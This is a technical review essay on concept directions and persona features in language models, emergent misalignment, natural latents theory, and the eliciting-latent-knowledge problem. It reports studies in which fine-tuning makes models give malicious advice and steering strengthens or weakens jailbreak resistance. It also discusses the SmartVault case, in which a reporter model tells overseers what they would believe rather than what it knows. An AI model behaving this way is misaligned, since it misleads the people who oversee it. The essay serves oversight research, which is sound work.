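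Yoo and Skapars credit Zou and colleagues' 2023 work on *representation engineering* with treating honesty and emotion as directions that researchers can both detect and intervene on. In the version that Wu and colleagues tested, a researcher takes differences between random pairs of activations, scales each difference to length one, and finds the direction along which they vary most. Yoo and Skapars also cite Arditi and colleagues, who reported in 2024 that a single direction can mediate whether a model refuses a request. Even a very effective refusal direction wouldn't settle whether the model shares our concept of a harmful request, because the direction might represent the decision to refuse rather than the reason for it.

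### Good detectors that steer badly

Wu and colleagues compared methods for detecting 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and for steering the models by those concepts. A language model graded each steered reply from 0 to 2 on whether it expressed the concept, whether it followed the user's instruction, and whether it was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three grades, so grades of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any grade makes the overall score zero.

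| Method | Detecting the concept (AUROC) | Steering by it (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| Direction trained to detect and steer | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | – |

*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model, and LoRA is a form of it that uses less compute by training only a small set of added weights. The prompting row covers detection by asking a language model to rate the concept's presence, and steering by written instruction.

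The linear probe detected concepts about as well as the difference of means, but its steering score was less than half as high. To see how this can happen, suppose the first number in an activation is *c* + *n*, the concept plus some noise, and the second is the noise *n* alone. A probe with weights (1, −1) recovers *c* exactly because the noise cancels. But strengthening the concept changes only the first number, so the right steering vector is (1, 0). Adding (1, −1) also changes the second number, which has nothing to do with the concept. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) cites a result from brain imaging as a reason not to interpret a classifier's weights as a clean picture of the signal.

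Counting words gave an AUROC of 0.914, so vocabulary alone could identify most of these concepts. A high detection score on this test is therefore weak evidence that a method has found a concept inside the model.

The same models could usually express a concept when a prompt asked for it, so the low steering scores are not evidence that they lack the concepts, either. The vectors mostly failed to reproduce whatever internal process the models normally use to express them. With every method, the replies also followed the user's instructions less well as *α* increased.

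Some of the failures came from bad labels. A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large dictionary of *features*, using only a few at a time. Each feature has a direction that researchers can use for steering. Nobody chooses the concepts in advance, and a language model usually labels each feature afterwards from the texts that activate it most. In this respect, a sparse autoencoder is closer to ontology identification than a difference of means, because the method starts with the model's distinctions and adds human names later.

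Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the usual feature labels with tags that users gave their own posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They kept the features that best matched a tag and tuned each one's strength separately. On topics from several of the sites, steering then scored about as well as Wu and colleagues' LoRA baseline, but still below prompting. They had also filtered for features with a strong effect on the model's output, but dropping this filter made little difference. A label that fitted what activates a feature usually also described the feature's effect well. This is encouraging evidence that models use some human concepts, but the concepts were topics such as baseball, which are much easier to define than deception. Jørgensen and Hansen still regard steering as controlled damage to the model, more useful for research than for deployed products.

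### Character traits and the Assistant axis

Chen and colleagues (2025) apply the difference of means to character traits and call the results *persona vectors*. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), an automated procedure needs only a plain-language description of a trait to extract the activations. Steering with a negative *α* suppresses the trait, which could help when fine-tuning has accidentally introduced it. The vector can also be used to monitor the model.

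Persona vectors begin with a trait that people have named. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, instead looked for the main way in which a model's characters differ from one another, and named it afterwards. They had three models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, play 275 roles ranging from consultants to ghosts, and averaged the activations for each role. The roles differed most along a direction running from fantastical characters, such as bards and leviathans, to professional ones, such as evaluators and reviewers. The roles fell in similar positions along this direction in all three models, with correlations above 0.92. The helpful AI Assistant, which the models play by default, lay almost at the professional end.

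Lu and colleagues defined the *Assistant axis* as the mean activation of the default Assistant minus the mean of the role-playing activations. When they told Qwen to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that Alibaba had developed it. When they steered it away from the Assistant, it answered that it was born in São Paulo. They also tested *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get round safety training, which produced harmful replies 65.3–88.5% of the time without steering. Steering towards the Assistant made the models more resistant to them.

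So the models do use something like "being the Assistant", but its boundary is unfamiliar. When steered strongly away from the Assistant, Llama and Gemma began to write mystical, poetic prose, which we wouldn't expect of a person who stopped being an assistant. Lu and colleagues also steered two base models, which had not been trained as assistants. Steering these towards the Assistant made them describe themselves more often as therapists or consultants, and less often as having a religious purpose. Perhaps the models merge helpfulness with being down-to-earth, which people keep separate. The list of roles may also be partly responsible. It includes oracles and ghosts, and the subtraction would carry over anything these had in common, just as role-play entered the deception vector above.

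The axis also differs from harmfulness. The angel and demon roles are about equally far from the Assistant, but Qwen gave harmful replies more often after playing the demon. Across all the roles, distance from the Assistant correlated only moderately with harmful replies (0.39–0.52).

Lu and colleagues used a gentler intervention called *activation capping*. If *v* has length one, *h*·*v* measures how far the activation *h* lies along the axis. When this number falls below a threshold, they add just enough of *v* to raise it to the threshold. Otherwise, they leave the activation alone. With a threshold of 3, an activation at 1 moves to 3, while one at 5 stays where it is. Capping reduced harmful replies to jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, without lowering their performance on four tests of ability. They compared many combinations of layers and thresholds on these same tests and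 reported the best, so the 60% figure may be somewhat too high.

### Emergent misalignment

In all of these experiments, a researcher chose which direction to push, but fine-tuning can show which directions a model changes by itself. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to answer coding requests with insecure code. The model then gave malicious replies to questions unrelated to code, an effect researchers call *emergent misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). Wang and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, got the same effect with bad advice on health, law and other subjects. After they trained GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, it responded to a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme.

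The model changed in a way that covers both car repair and bank robbery, and people can easily name what these have in common. A much narrower lesson, such as "give wrong answers about cars", would also have fitted the training data. One explanation is that the model already had an internal state that influences many kinds of bad behaviour, and strengthening it was an easy way to fit the data. A control experiment supports this explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that Betley and colleagues saw no broad misalignment when the users in the training data asked for the same insecure code for educational purposes. The replies were identical, so the broad misalignment must depend on something about the context, and the assistant's apparent intention is a natural candidate.

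Wang and colleagues looked for this state with a sparse autoencoder that had 2.1 million features. They found the 1,000 features whose activity rose most after fine-tuning on bad advice, steered GPT-4o with each, and kept the ten that affected misalignment most. The feature with the strongest effect is most active on the speech of morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona". Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it made the misaligned models behave better. It also became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, even though the model still scored 0% on their misalignment test.

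The ten features don't correspond neatly to "evil", and several represent kinds of sarcasm. Adding the toxic persona feature made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while adding a satire feature caused factual errors. GPT-4o seems to split what people call misalignment into several characters, including some that people would merely find annoying. This looks more like partial convergence than a shared concept.

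Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the analysis on four open-weight models. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful answers to medical, legal or security questions made 17–35% of the models' answers misaligned. They then chose about 30 features per model whose labels suggested a connection to misalignment, such as manipulation or jailbreaks. In Gemma 3 27B, adding a single feature for a harmful jailbreak persona made 62% of answers misaligned, more than fine-tuning did in any of the four models.

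They also tested whether steering along any direction would have the same effect. For three of the models, they steered with 50 random features from the same pool of features that fine-tuning had shifted. At the best strength for each feature, the random features produced misaligned answers 0.06–0.20% of the time on average, against 2.2–4.6% for the chosen features. So the labels carry information about what the features do. But they did not report this control for Gemma 3 27B, the model with the 62% result.

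Only 20% of the chosen features with promising labels produced misalignment when steered, and a feature's activity could rise a lot during fine-tuning even if steering it had little effect. The features that best induced misalignment in Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B also failed to suppress it reliably in models trained on different subjects. Those models could evidently misbehave without relying on the feature that had been enough to make a well-behaved model misbehave.

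Some of the successes are hard to interpret. After Gemma 2 9B was trained on bad medical advice, adding a feature for polite expressions of uncertainty cut its rate of misaligned answers from 27.5% to 1.25%. Politeness may be closely tied to good character inside the model. Or a model made to hedge may be unable to sound tyrannical, in which case steering changed the tone of the answers without removing the cause of the misalignment.

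*Concept ablation* during fine-tuning is a better test of what the model relies on. To ablate a direction, a researcher subtracts each activation's component along it, so ablating (1, 0) turns (5, 4) into (0, 4). According to Yoo and Skapars, Casademunt and colleagues (2025) identified concepts from automated plain-language descriptions and reduced misaligned behaviour by ablating them during training. The model then has to fit the training data without the ablated concept. If the bad behaviour stops spreading to other subjects, it had probably been spreading through that concept. Ablating a direction that mixes two concepts would remove both.

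### Rival explanations of emergent misalignment

Giordani argues that narrow training erodes a model's earlier safety training, so the base model's behaviour returns. He compared three versions of a Qwen coding model: the base model, the version trained to follow instructions, and a version further trained on insecure code. The base model and the insecure-code model both assigned fairly high probabilities to the words in a reply where an AI wishes it could kill dangerous humans, while the instruction-trained model assigned them much lower probabilities.

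This explanation does not easily account for one of Wang and colleagues' experiments. They fine-tuned a version of GPT-4o that had never been trained to refuse harmful requests, and it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version, even though it had little safety training to lose. But it had been trained as a helpful assistant, and losing that training could explain the misalignment.

Even if misalignment training erodes the assistant persona, there would still be evidence for a broad internal concept. Giordani finds a direction that responds both to insecure code and to harmful replies in general. He disagrees with Wang and colleagues mainly about whether the model gains a villainous persona or loses its assistant persona, and both may happen. Vetter and colleagues found that misalignment training strengthened features for jailbreak personas and manipulation and weakened those for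 refusal and for identifying as an assistant. In Llama 3.1 8B, restoring a feature for claims to be an assistant reduced misaligned answers after training on bad medical advice from 22.9% to 1.7%.

A more deflationary possibility is that any unusual training disturbs a model's behaviour. In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences and, separately, on toilet-related themes. Neither dataset was harmful, but 5.88% and 4.52% of the coherent answers, respectively, were misaligned. Vetter and colleagues found far higher rates for the same model, 23–27%, and their harmless training on the same subjects produced almost no misalignment. However, the two teams scored answers differently, and when Gupta and colleagues regraded one set of answers with different judges and cut-offs, the misalignment rate ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%.

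Superficial features of the training data can also mislead researchers. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen 2.5 14B on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad advice again. At first, 40 good examples seemed to cure the model of misalignment, and the second round of bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the rapid cure largely disappeared, and bad advice could misalign the model again. A sudden rotation in the fine-tuned weights, which earlier work had linked to the start of misalignment, also did not appear in the later rounds. Rao and colleagues did not test persona features, but Wang and colleagues' report that 120 examples of secure code cured a model should also be checked for the effect of length.

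Misalignment also spreads unevenly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on a test question before narrow training could predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards. A persona that simply switched on wouldn't explain this. How far a persona affects an answer may depend on how the model already represents the question, or the training's effects may spread between prompts through similarities that have no simple human name.

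## When is a translation between a model's concepts and ours guaranteed to exist?

If misalignment can spread through similarities that have no simple human name, parts of a model might not translate into our concepts at all. This could be true even of a model that predicts well, because two models can make the same testable predictions and have completely different internals. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) takes this problem from Quine (1975).

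Suppose two accurate thermometers hang in the same room. One person predicts their readings by thinking about the room's temperature. Another has no notion of temperature and has only learned that the second thermometer always shows the same number as the first. Their predictions are equally good, so we couldn't tell from the readings which of them thinks about temperature. But we could still translate between them, because we can read the temperature off the first thermometer. Wentworth and Lorell work out when a translation like this must exist, however strange the other mind's concepts are.

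### The natural latents theorem

Wentworth and Lorell imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who predict two parts of the world, *X*₁ and *X*₂, called observables. For oversight, we can think of Alice as a human and Bob as an AI. Each of them explains the observables with a *latent variable*, a quantity that an agent doesn't observe but infers to explain what it does observe. Call Alice's latent *A* and Bob's *B*. The theorem makes two assumptions:

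- *Agreement*: Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of values of *X*₁ and *X*₂.
- *Mediation*: each agent's latent accounts for everything that connects *X*₁ and *X*₂. Once Bob knows *B*, learning *X*₁ tells him nothing more about *X*₂, so P(*X*₁, *X*₂ | *B*) = P(*X*₁ | *B*) · P(*X*₂ | *B*). The same holds for Alice and *A*.

Alice wants a guarantee that *A* is a function of *B*, so that anyone who knew the value of Bob's latent could in principle work out the value of hers. She doesn't know which latent Bob uses, so the guarantee has to cover every latent that the assumptions allow. Wentworth and Lorell prove that she has this guarantee if and only if *A* also satisfies *redundancy*, which means that she could recover *A* from *X*₁ alone and also from *X*₂ alone:

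*A* = *f*₁(*X*₁) = *f*₂(*X*₂)

A latent that satisfies both mediation and redundancy is a *natural latent*.

Intuitively, the "if" direction holds because *B* carries everything that *X*₁ and *X*₂ have in common, and *A* is one of those things. Suppose *A* is the room's temperature, and Bob, knowing *B*, still thinks 20° and 30° are equally likely. Each thermometer shows the temperature, and by mediation the two readings are independent once Bob knows *B*. He would then expect the first to show 20° and the second 30° a quarter of the time. But the thermometers never disagree, and Bob knows this because he and Alice make the same predictions. The same contradiction arises whenever *B* leaves Bob unsure of the temperature, so each value of *B* must correspond to exactly one temperature.

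For the "only if" direction, Bob can use *X*₁ itself as his latent, because once he knows *X*₁, learning it again tells him nothing new about *X*₂. Alice's guarantee has to cover this choice, so *A* must be a function of *X*₁. Bob could also have chosen *X*₂, so *A* must be a function of *X*₂ as well. These two requirements together are the redundancy condition.

The argument for "if" doesn't use the assumption that Alice's latent satisfies mediation. The concept "warmer than 25°" doesn't explain everything the thermometers have in common, but either thermometer shows whether it applies, so it too must be a function of *B*. This helps with oversight, because few of the concepts overseers care about would explain everything that two parts of the world share. To get a guarantee for such a concept, overseers only need to check redundancy. If *A* also satisfies mediation, every other redundant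 concept is a function of *A*. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, each latent is a function of the other.

Now suppose that Alice's latent is the temperature together with the speed of one air molecule near the first thermometer. This latent still satisfies mediation, but the second thermometer's reading gives no information about the molecule's speed, so Bob could explain both readings without keeping track of it. He might keep track of it anyway, so although Alice loses her guarantee when redundancy fails, she may still find a translation into the latent that Bob uses.

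### A gas and a biased coin

Redundancy rarely holds exactly. Wentworth and Lorell's main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. We can estimate the temperature very precisely from either of two separate chunks of the gas, as long as each contains a great many molecules. Because the molecules move chaotically, one chunk reveals almost nothing about the other beyond the temperature. Temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent. An AI might predict the gas with quantities that no physicist has thought of, but if those quantities explain the connection between the chunks, they must also determine the temperature almost exactly.

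The theorem measures "almost" in bits of entropy, the average uncertainty that remains about a concept. A fair coin toss has one bit. If *B* falls short of mediation by *ε*₁ bits and *A* falls short of redundancy by *ε*₂ bits, then knowing *B* leaves at most *ε*₁ + 2*ε*₂ bits of uncertainty about *A*.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example in which Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes which side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. Before she starts, she considers every bias from 0 to 1 equally likely. The observables are the two batches of flips, *A* is the majority side in the first batch, and *B* is the coin's bias. The flips are independent once we know the bias, so *ε*₁ = 0.

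The first batch determines its own majority exactly. The second batch usually has the same majority, but may not if the coin is nearly fair. A thousand flips give the bias to within about 0.03, so the doubtful cases are biases between 0.47 and 0.53. These make up 6% of the range, and the uncertainty there is roughly one bit, which suggests an average of about 0.06 bits. The exact calculation gives *ε*₂ = 0.058. The bias therefore leaves at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the majority.

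Wentworth and Lorell leave it as an exercise to show that the bound can be halved. Once Carol knows the bias, she can learn nothing more about the first batch from the second, so the bias must be at least as informative about the first batch's majority as the second batch is. The second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about that majority, so the bias leaves at most that much.

For a concept with only two values, we can turn bits into a rate of errors. If someone who knows *B* thinks that the concept applies with probability *p*, their best guess is wrong with probability min(*p*, 1 − *p*). Their uncertainty is the binary entropy,

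*H*(*p*) = −*p* · log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) · log₂(1 − *p*)

This is always at least 2 · min(*p*, 1 − *p*). The two are equal when *p* is 0, ½ or 1, and the entropy curve bulges above the straight lines between those points. So if 0.12 bits of uncertainty remain on average, the best guess is wrong at most 6% of the time. (In Carol's case, the true error rate is only about 1.3%.)

A translation with an average error of 6% may still be useless for oversight. Carol's errors nearly all come from coins that are almost fair, and an overseer's errors might all come from the rare cases that matter most. Suppose that 1.6% of an AI's statements are deceptive. Someone who knows only this rate has just 0.12 bits of uncertainty about whether a given statement is deceptive, so a bound of 0.12 bits would not guarantee the overseer any further information. A translator that called every statement honest would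 be right 98.4% of the time and miss every deception.

### A translation that nobody can find

The theorem assumes very little about the AI. Alice and Bob need to agree only about the two observables, so the theorem can apply even if the AI predicts the rest of the world better than we do. The "if" argument requires even less agreement, only that Bob also expects *X*₁ and *X*₂ to give the same value of *A*. Mediation is also easy to satisfy. If a network reads *X*₁ and then predicts *X*₂, its prediction can depend on *X*₁ only through the activations it carries forward, so those activations together satisfy mediation under the network's own predictions.

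However, the theorem shows only that a function from *B* to *A* exists, not that it is short or that anyone could find it, and alien representations are exactly those with no translation of practical length. Chan, Lang and Jenner (2023), in *Natural Abstractions*, had already raised this problem with Wentworth's earlier results. Their example is a one-way permutation, a way of scrambling data that is easy to carry out but infeasible to reverse. If Bob stored the temperature in scrambled form, his latent would contain all the information about the temperature, but nobody could read it. Wentworth agreed entirely and replied that he had spent the past month mainly on how minds encode their concepts. The 2025 theorem still deals only with how much information a latent carries.

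The guarantee may also cover the wrong concept. In the SmartVault example, let *X*₁ be the camera image and *X*₂ the reading of a weight sensor under the diamond. As long as both devices work, either one reveals whether the diamond is in the vault. If a thief could fool both, they would still agree after the diamond was gone. Alice could always recover the concept "the sensors show a diamond" from either device, so the theorem would guarantee a translation for that concept instead of "the diamond is in the vault". Alice could instead choose observables that aren't sensors, such as the light reflecting off the diamond and the dent it makes in its cushion. These would be harder to fake, but Alice would have to know that she and the AI make the same predictions about parts of the vault she can't see.

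### Deception, harm and consent

To apply the theorem to deception, we need two parts of the world that each reveal whether someone is being deceptive. The wording of a reply usually can't be one of them. For example, the lies and honest denials that Al Zami and colleagues compared had identical wording.

The most promising cases are long-running deceptions. Either an embezzler's altered accounts or their private messages to an accomplice might be enough to reveal the scheme. If an AI had a latent that explained why the accounts and the messages fit together, that latent would have to determine whether embezzlement was going on. A white lie about a dress is at the other extreme. It may differ from a sincere compliment only in a passing thought, in which case an AI could predict the rest of the evening perfectly without representing whether the compliment was sincere.

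The theorem is more promising for what people *mean* by "lie". Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a die rolled 1,000 times. The first 500 rolls and the last 500 give nearly the same estimate of the die's bias, and the two sets of rolls are independent once we know the bias, so the bias is approximately a natural latent. Human usage may work similarly. If we split a very large collection of people's judgements about lies in half, each half would probably show the same pattern, including the cases on which people disagree. An AI that could explain what the halves have in common would have to represent that pattern in some form.

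Such an AI would have the information to predict whether people would call something a lie if they knew all the facts. But this wouldn't guarantee that it represents whether a particular statement *is* a lie, which also depends on what the speaker believes. The guarantee also wouldn't cover situations unlike any that people have judged, because the verdict couldn't be learned from either half of the collection.

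Some harms are easy to infer from separate pieces of evidence. A broken leg shows up on an X-ray and in how the person walks. But if someone loses a job offer because of a false rumour, the harm is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the rumour. There may not be two separate pieces of evidence that each show that difference, and the person may never find out.

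A concept similar to consent can satisfy the conditions better than consent itself. A clinic and its patient may each keep a copy of a signed form, so either copy shows that the patient signed. But it may be impossible to tell from either copy whether the patient understood the form and signed it freely. The theorem would then guarantee a translation for "signed the form" but not for "consented". People can partly fix this by creating more evidence. For example, if a nurse asks the patient to explain the procedure in their own words and records the answer, it becomes easier to tell whether the patient understood.

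All three concepts come closest to meeting the conditions in well-documented cases and are furthest from meeting them in hidden ones, where overseers would most want to consult the AI's beliefs. The AI might still represent the hidden cases. Probes have found information about knowledge and truth in activations even when the replies were identical and so didn't reveal it, so real networks may well contain more than the theorem guarantees.

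### Condensation

The theorem covers one latent at a time, but people and AIs have whole systems of concepts, some of which apply much more widely than others. Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) gives conditions under which two such systems must correspond. Demski's review of the theory, *Condensation* (2025), explains it using the example of an information desk.

Visitors come to the desk with one or more questions from a known list. The answers are in notebooks, and each notebook is tagged with the questions it helps to answer. A clerk fetches every notebook that has a tag matching any of the visitor's questions. The cost is the total amount of text the clerk fetches, and thinking is free. Suppose one question is about fluid mechanics and needs 30 pages of its own, another is about population dynamics and needs 20, and both need the same 10 pages on differential equations.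 There are several ways to organise the notebooks:

| Arrangement | Pages fetched for fluids | Pages fetched for populations | Pages fetched for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential equations in a separate notebook | 40 | 30 | 60 |
| Differential equations copied into both notebooks | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| Everything in one notebook | 60 | 60 | 60 |

Only the separate notebook keeps the amount of reading to a minimum for every possible visitor. In the mathematical version, the notebooks are latent variables and the minimum amount of reading is the joint entropy of the answers. A system that reaches this minimum for every set of questions is a *perfect condensation*.

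Eisenstat proves that any two systems that are close enough to perfect on the same questions must approximately correspond. If we know the contents of a notebook in one system and of every notebook that has all of its tags and more, we can approximately work out the contents of the matching group in the other system, and vice versa. So if a person and an AI both organised their knowledge this well, they would agree on a network of concepts and on which questions each concept bears on.

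This guarantee is much broader than Wentworth and Lorell's, but it requires more of the AI. Their theorem allows Bob to use the whole of *X*₁ as his latent, however wasteful that is, while Eisenstat's also requires Bob's concepts to be well organised. Nobody has shown that training a network to predict text gives it concepts of this kind.

In other cases, no good condensation exists. Suppose two switches control the lamp in a corridor, and the lamp is on exactly when the switches are in different positions. If each switch is equally likely to be up or down, independently of the other, then learning any one of the three facts (the position of either switch, or whether the lamp is on) tells us nothing about either of the others. No two facts share information that we could put in a common notebook, so we need three notebooks of one bit each. Someone who asks about all three facts must fetch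 three bits, even though two would be enough, since any two of the facts determine the third.

Demski also objects that the theory ignores how much computation is needed, so a notebook could be very hard to use and still get a perfect score. The result also depends on visitors asking several questions at once and on clerks fetching every notebook with a matching tag, assumptions Demski finds hard to justify except by the results they produce. If visitors asked one question at a time and storage were unlimited, we could compress each answer separately and would have no reason to form shared concepts.

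*Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng et al., 2025) shows that when data come in classes that differ enough from one another, the hidden concepts behind the data can be identified without assuming what type of concepts they are. If the classes are not diverse enough to identify every concept, comparing some of the classes can still identify as many concepts as possible. This partial guarantee could be valuable for oversight, because an overseer may only need a few concepts. But an overseer looking for deception, for example, would still need a reason to believe that it is among the concepts such a method would recover.

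### Criticisms of natural abstraction theory

The theorem grew out of Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which holds that the world can be described by small, high-level summaries and that many different minds learn to use the same ones. Chan, Lang and Jenner reviewed the theory behind the hypothesis in 2023. Some of their criticisms also apply to the 2025 theorem, though it addresses one of them fairly well.

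Their deepest criticism is that the results depend on how we divide the world into variables. They give the example of two particles that are always on the same side of a line. For illustration, suppose the midpoint between the particles is at −5 or 5, the first particle's position minus the second's is −2 or 2, and all four combinations are equally likely. The particles are then at (6, 4), (4, 6), (−4, −6) or (−6, −4). We can tell which side the pair is on from either particle's position, so "the pair is on the right" satisfies redundancy. But we could also describe the system by its midpoint and the difference between the positions, and physicists use both descriptions. The midpoint and the difference are independent, so we can't tell which side the pair is on from the difference alone, and redundancy fails.

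Wentworth replied that the physical world has a strongly preferred way of being divided up, because causes act locally. He argued that it wouldn't make sense to use variables that mix the states of distant patches of space, and that how we describe the state within a patch doesn't affect the results. One of the critics was still doubtful, because it seems reasonable to describe many particles by their centre of mass and their distances from it.

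I think Wentworth's reply works better for temperature than for deception. We can point to two separate chunks of gas, but it is much less clear how to divide someone's beliefs, intentions and words into parts. The 2025 theorem assumes that Alice and Bob can agree on a division, so it doesn't settle the disagreement.

Chan, Lang and Jenner also objected that earlier theorems applied only in an infinite limit, such as what we can learn about a system from infinitely far away. A gear's speed of rotation matters to someone standing next to it, but it is irrelevant to someone in another galaxy because noise has hidden it. Wentworth agreed with this too, and later admitted that finite cases were harder than he had expected. The theory has since advanced, and in the coin example it gives a numerical bound for two finite batches of flips. The bound gets worse as the number of observables grows,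 which is why Wentworth and Lorell group the 1,000 rolls of the die into two batches instead of treating each roll as an observable.

The existing theorems also did not show that different minds will learn the same abstractions. Wentworth largely accepted this, and conceded that he had been too quick to call it "basically proven" that a small summary captures whatever is relevant far away. The 2025 paper gives plausible but informal reasons to expect that minds will converge, not theorems about what training produces. A natural latent contains the least information that can explain the connection between the observables, so using it would help a system with limited capacity. It is also recoverable from any one observable, so it is useful to a system that can't rely on all of its inputs.

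Even if minds learn the same information, they may divide it into different concepts. Any patch of a gear reveals both its speed of rotation and its temperature. One mind might track these two quantities and another might track their sum and difference, though both would have the same information. Chan, Lang and Jenner note that the mathematics describes all the redundant information together, without picking out separate concepts. Condensation only partly solves this problem, because it separates concepts that bear on different questions but lumps together any that bear on exactly the same ones. A theorem of this kind could therefore guarantee that a model has all the information it needs to tell lies from honest mistakes, even if the model's own concepts don't separate the two.

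Chan, Lang and Jenner conclude that people should judge the hypothesis mainly on evidence from real systems. Wentworth and Lorell cite such evidence, including babies' ability to learn a word from a handful of examples and a 2024 study in which Huh and colleagues proposed that increasingly capable networks converge on a common representation. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, point out that the evidence for this proposal comes from a fairly weak test. It checks whether the examples closest to a picture in a vision model are also the ones closest to its caption in a language model. Two models could have all the same nearest neighbours even if the distances between examples differed. Shi and colleagues conclude that whether whole representations converge "remains open".

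## Would training produce a model that reports its beliefs in our terms?

Training may not find a short translation between a model's concepts and ours, even when one exists. The natural method is to train the model to answer questions in plain language by rewarding correct answers. But people can check only some of the answers, and a model could do well on those by predicting what people would say instead of reporting what it believes. Christiano and colleagues call the problem of getting a model to report its beliefs *eliciting latent knowledge* (ELK).

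### The SmartVault

The SmartVault is full of sensors and devices for protecting its diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but can't operate the devices well, so an AI operates them. Part of the AI is a *predictor*, a network that takes the recent video and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate some of these predicted videos, and another model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then uses a search to choose the actions whose predicted video would get the best rating.

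Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the predicted video would look just as good. Christiano and colleagues argue that the predictor must in some sense know about the trick, because otherwise it couldn't predict what the camera will show afterwards. The owner could install more cameras, but would have to keep adding them as the security system found action sequences that fooled the new ones.

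The researchers would rather get the answer from the predictor, so they add a *reporter*, a second output that reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" An honest "no" would be enough to reject a plan, even if nobody understood how the trick worked. The simplest way to train the reporter is to use easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and people can tell from the video what happened. The researchers hope it will then answer honestly in hard cases too.

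### Two reporters with the same score

Training could produce either of two reporters. A *direct translator* translates the predictor's own information about the diamond into human terms. A *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video to predict what a person would conclude, and gives that answer. In every case that people can label correctly, their conclusion is true, so both reporters give the same answer and get the same score. Their answers differ only when the evidence would mislead a person.

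We can write both reporters as formulas. A person's model of the world has four parts, (*S*, *P*, Ω, *O*):

- *S* is the set of histories the person can imagine, such as "a thief came in and took the diamond".
- *P* gives the probability of each history.
- Ω is the set of possible observations.
- *O*(*s*) is what the person would observe if history *s* were true.

The AI's model is (*S*′, *P*′, Ω, *O*′). Only Ω is the same, because the person and the AI receive the same observations. A map *c* from *S*′ to *S* turns each history in the AI's terms into one in human terms, for example by grouping atoms into objects. Given an observation ω and a question *q*, the two answers are

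intended answer = Answer(*q*, *c*(*P*′(*s*′ | *O*′(*s*′) = ω)))

simulated answer = Answer(*q*, *P*(*s* | *O*(*s*) = ω))

The reporter gets the intended answer by finding which of the AI's histories fit the observation, translating them with *c*, and reading off the answer. It gets the simulated answer by finding which human histories fit the observation.

For example, let ω be a list of actions and a video of the diamond, and suppose it fits two histories, one in which the diamond is safe and one in which a thief has replaced it with a fake. The AI understands what the actions do and gives the fake a probability of 98%, while a person who can't follow the actions gives it 1%. The intended answer is that the diamond is almost certainly gone, and the simulated answer is that it is almost certainly there. The map *c* doesn't appear in the second formula, so a reporter can get a perfect training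 score without any link between the AI's concept of a diamond and ours.

Even the intended answer leaves things out. If people had no concept of bacteria, *c* would describe an infection as unexplained coughing, though people could at least ask about the coughing.

### Harder cases with labels we can trust

Separating the two reporters requires cases where an observer would be wrong but the label is right. Christiano and colleagues suggest having a person run the vault, try to fool the people watching, and then label what happened. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses that a person could find. The operator exploits one, while an observer checks for three others, sees no sign of them, and concludes that nothing is wrong. Training will penalize a reporter that simulates this observer, but not one that simulates an observer who checks for all hundred. That second reporter would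 still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

AI assistants could try to teach people the physics. The researchers reply that training a network to make predictions may take far fewer resources than doing science, even with assistants. It might be possible to train a network that predicts how proteins fold long before there are enough resources to train one that explains it. The reporter could then simulate the best-informed people that the available resources allow, and miss whatever the predictor has learned beyond what those people understand.

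Another proposal is to search for the change to people's model of the world that most improves their predictions, and have them adopt it. In the worst case, the best model contains nothing that corresponds to "diamond", so people who adopted it could no longer say whether the diamond was in the vault. This would be much less of a worry if good predictors shared our concepts. Shared concepts help the other two proposals less, because a predictor can have exactly our concept of a diamond and still know physics that we don't.

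### How long each reporter has to be

If both reporters fit the labels perfectly, the outcome depends on which one is easier to learn. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that neural networks tend to learn simpler functions first. Training will therefore probably favor the simpler reporter, and shared concepts make the most difference by affecting which one is simpler.

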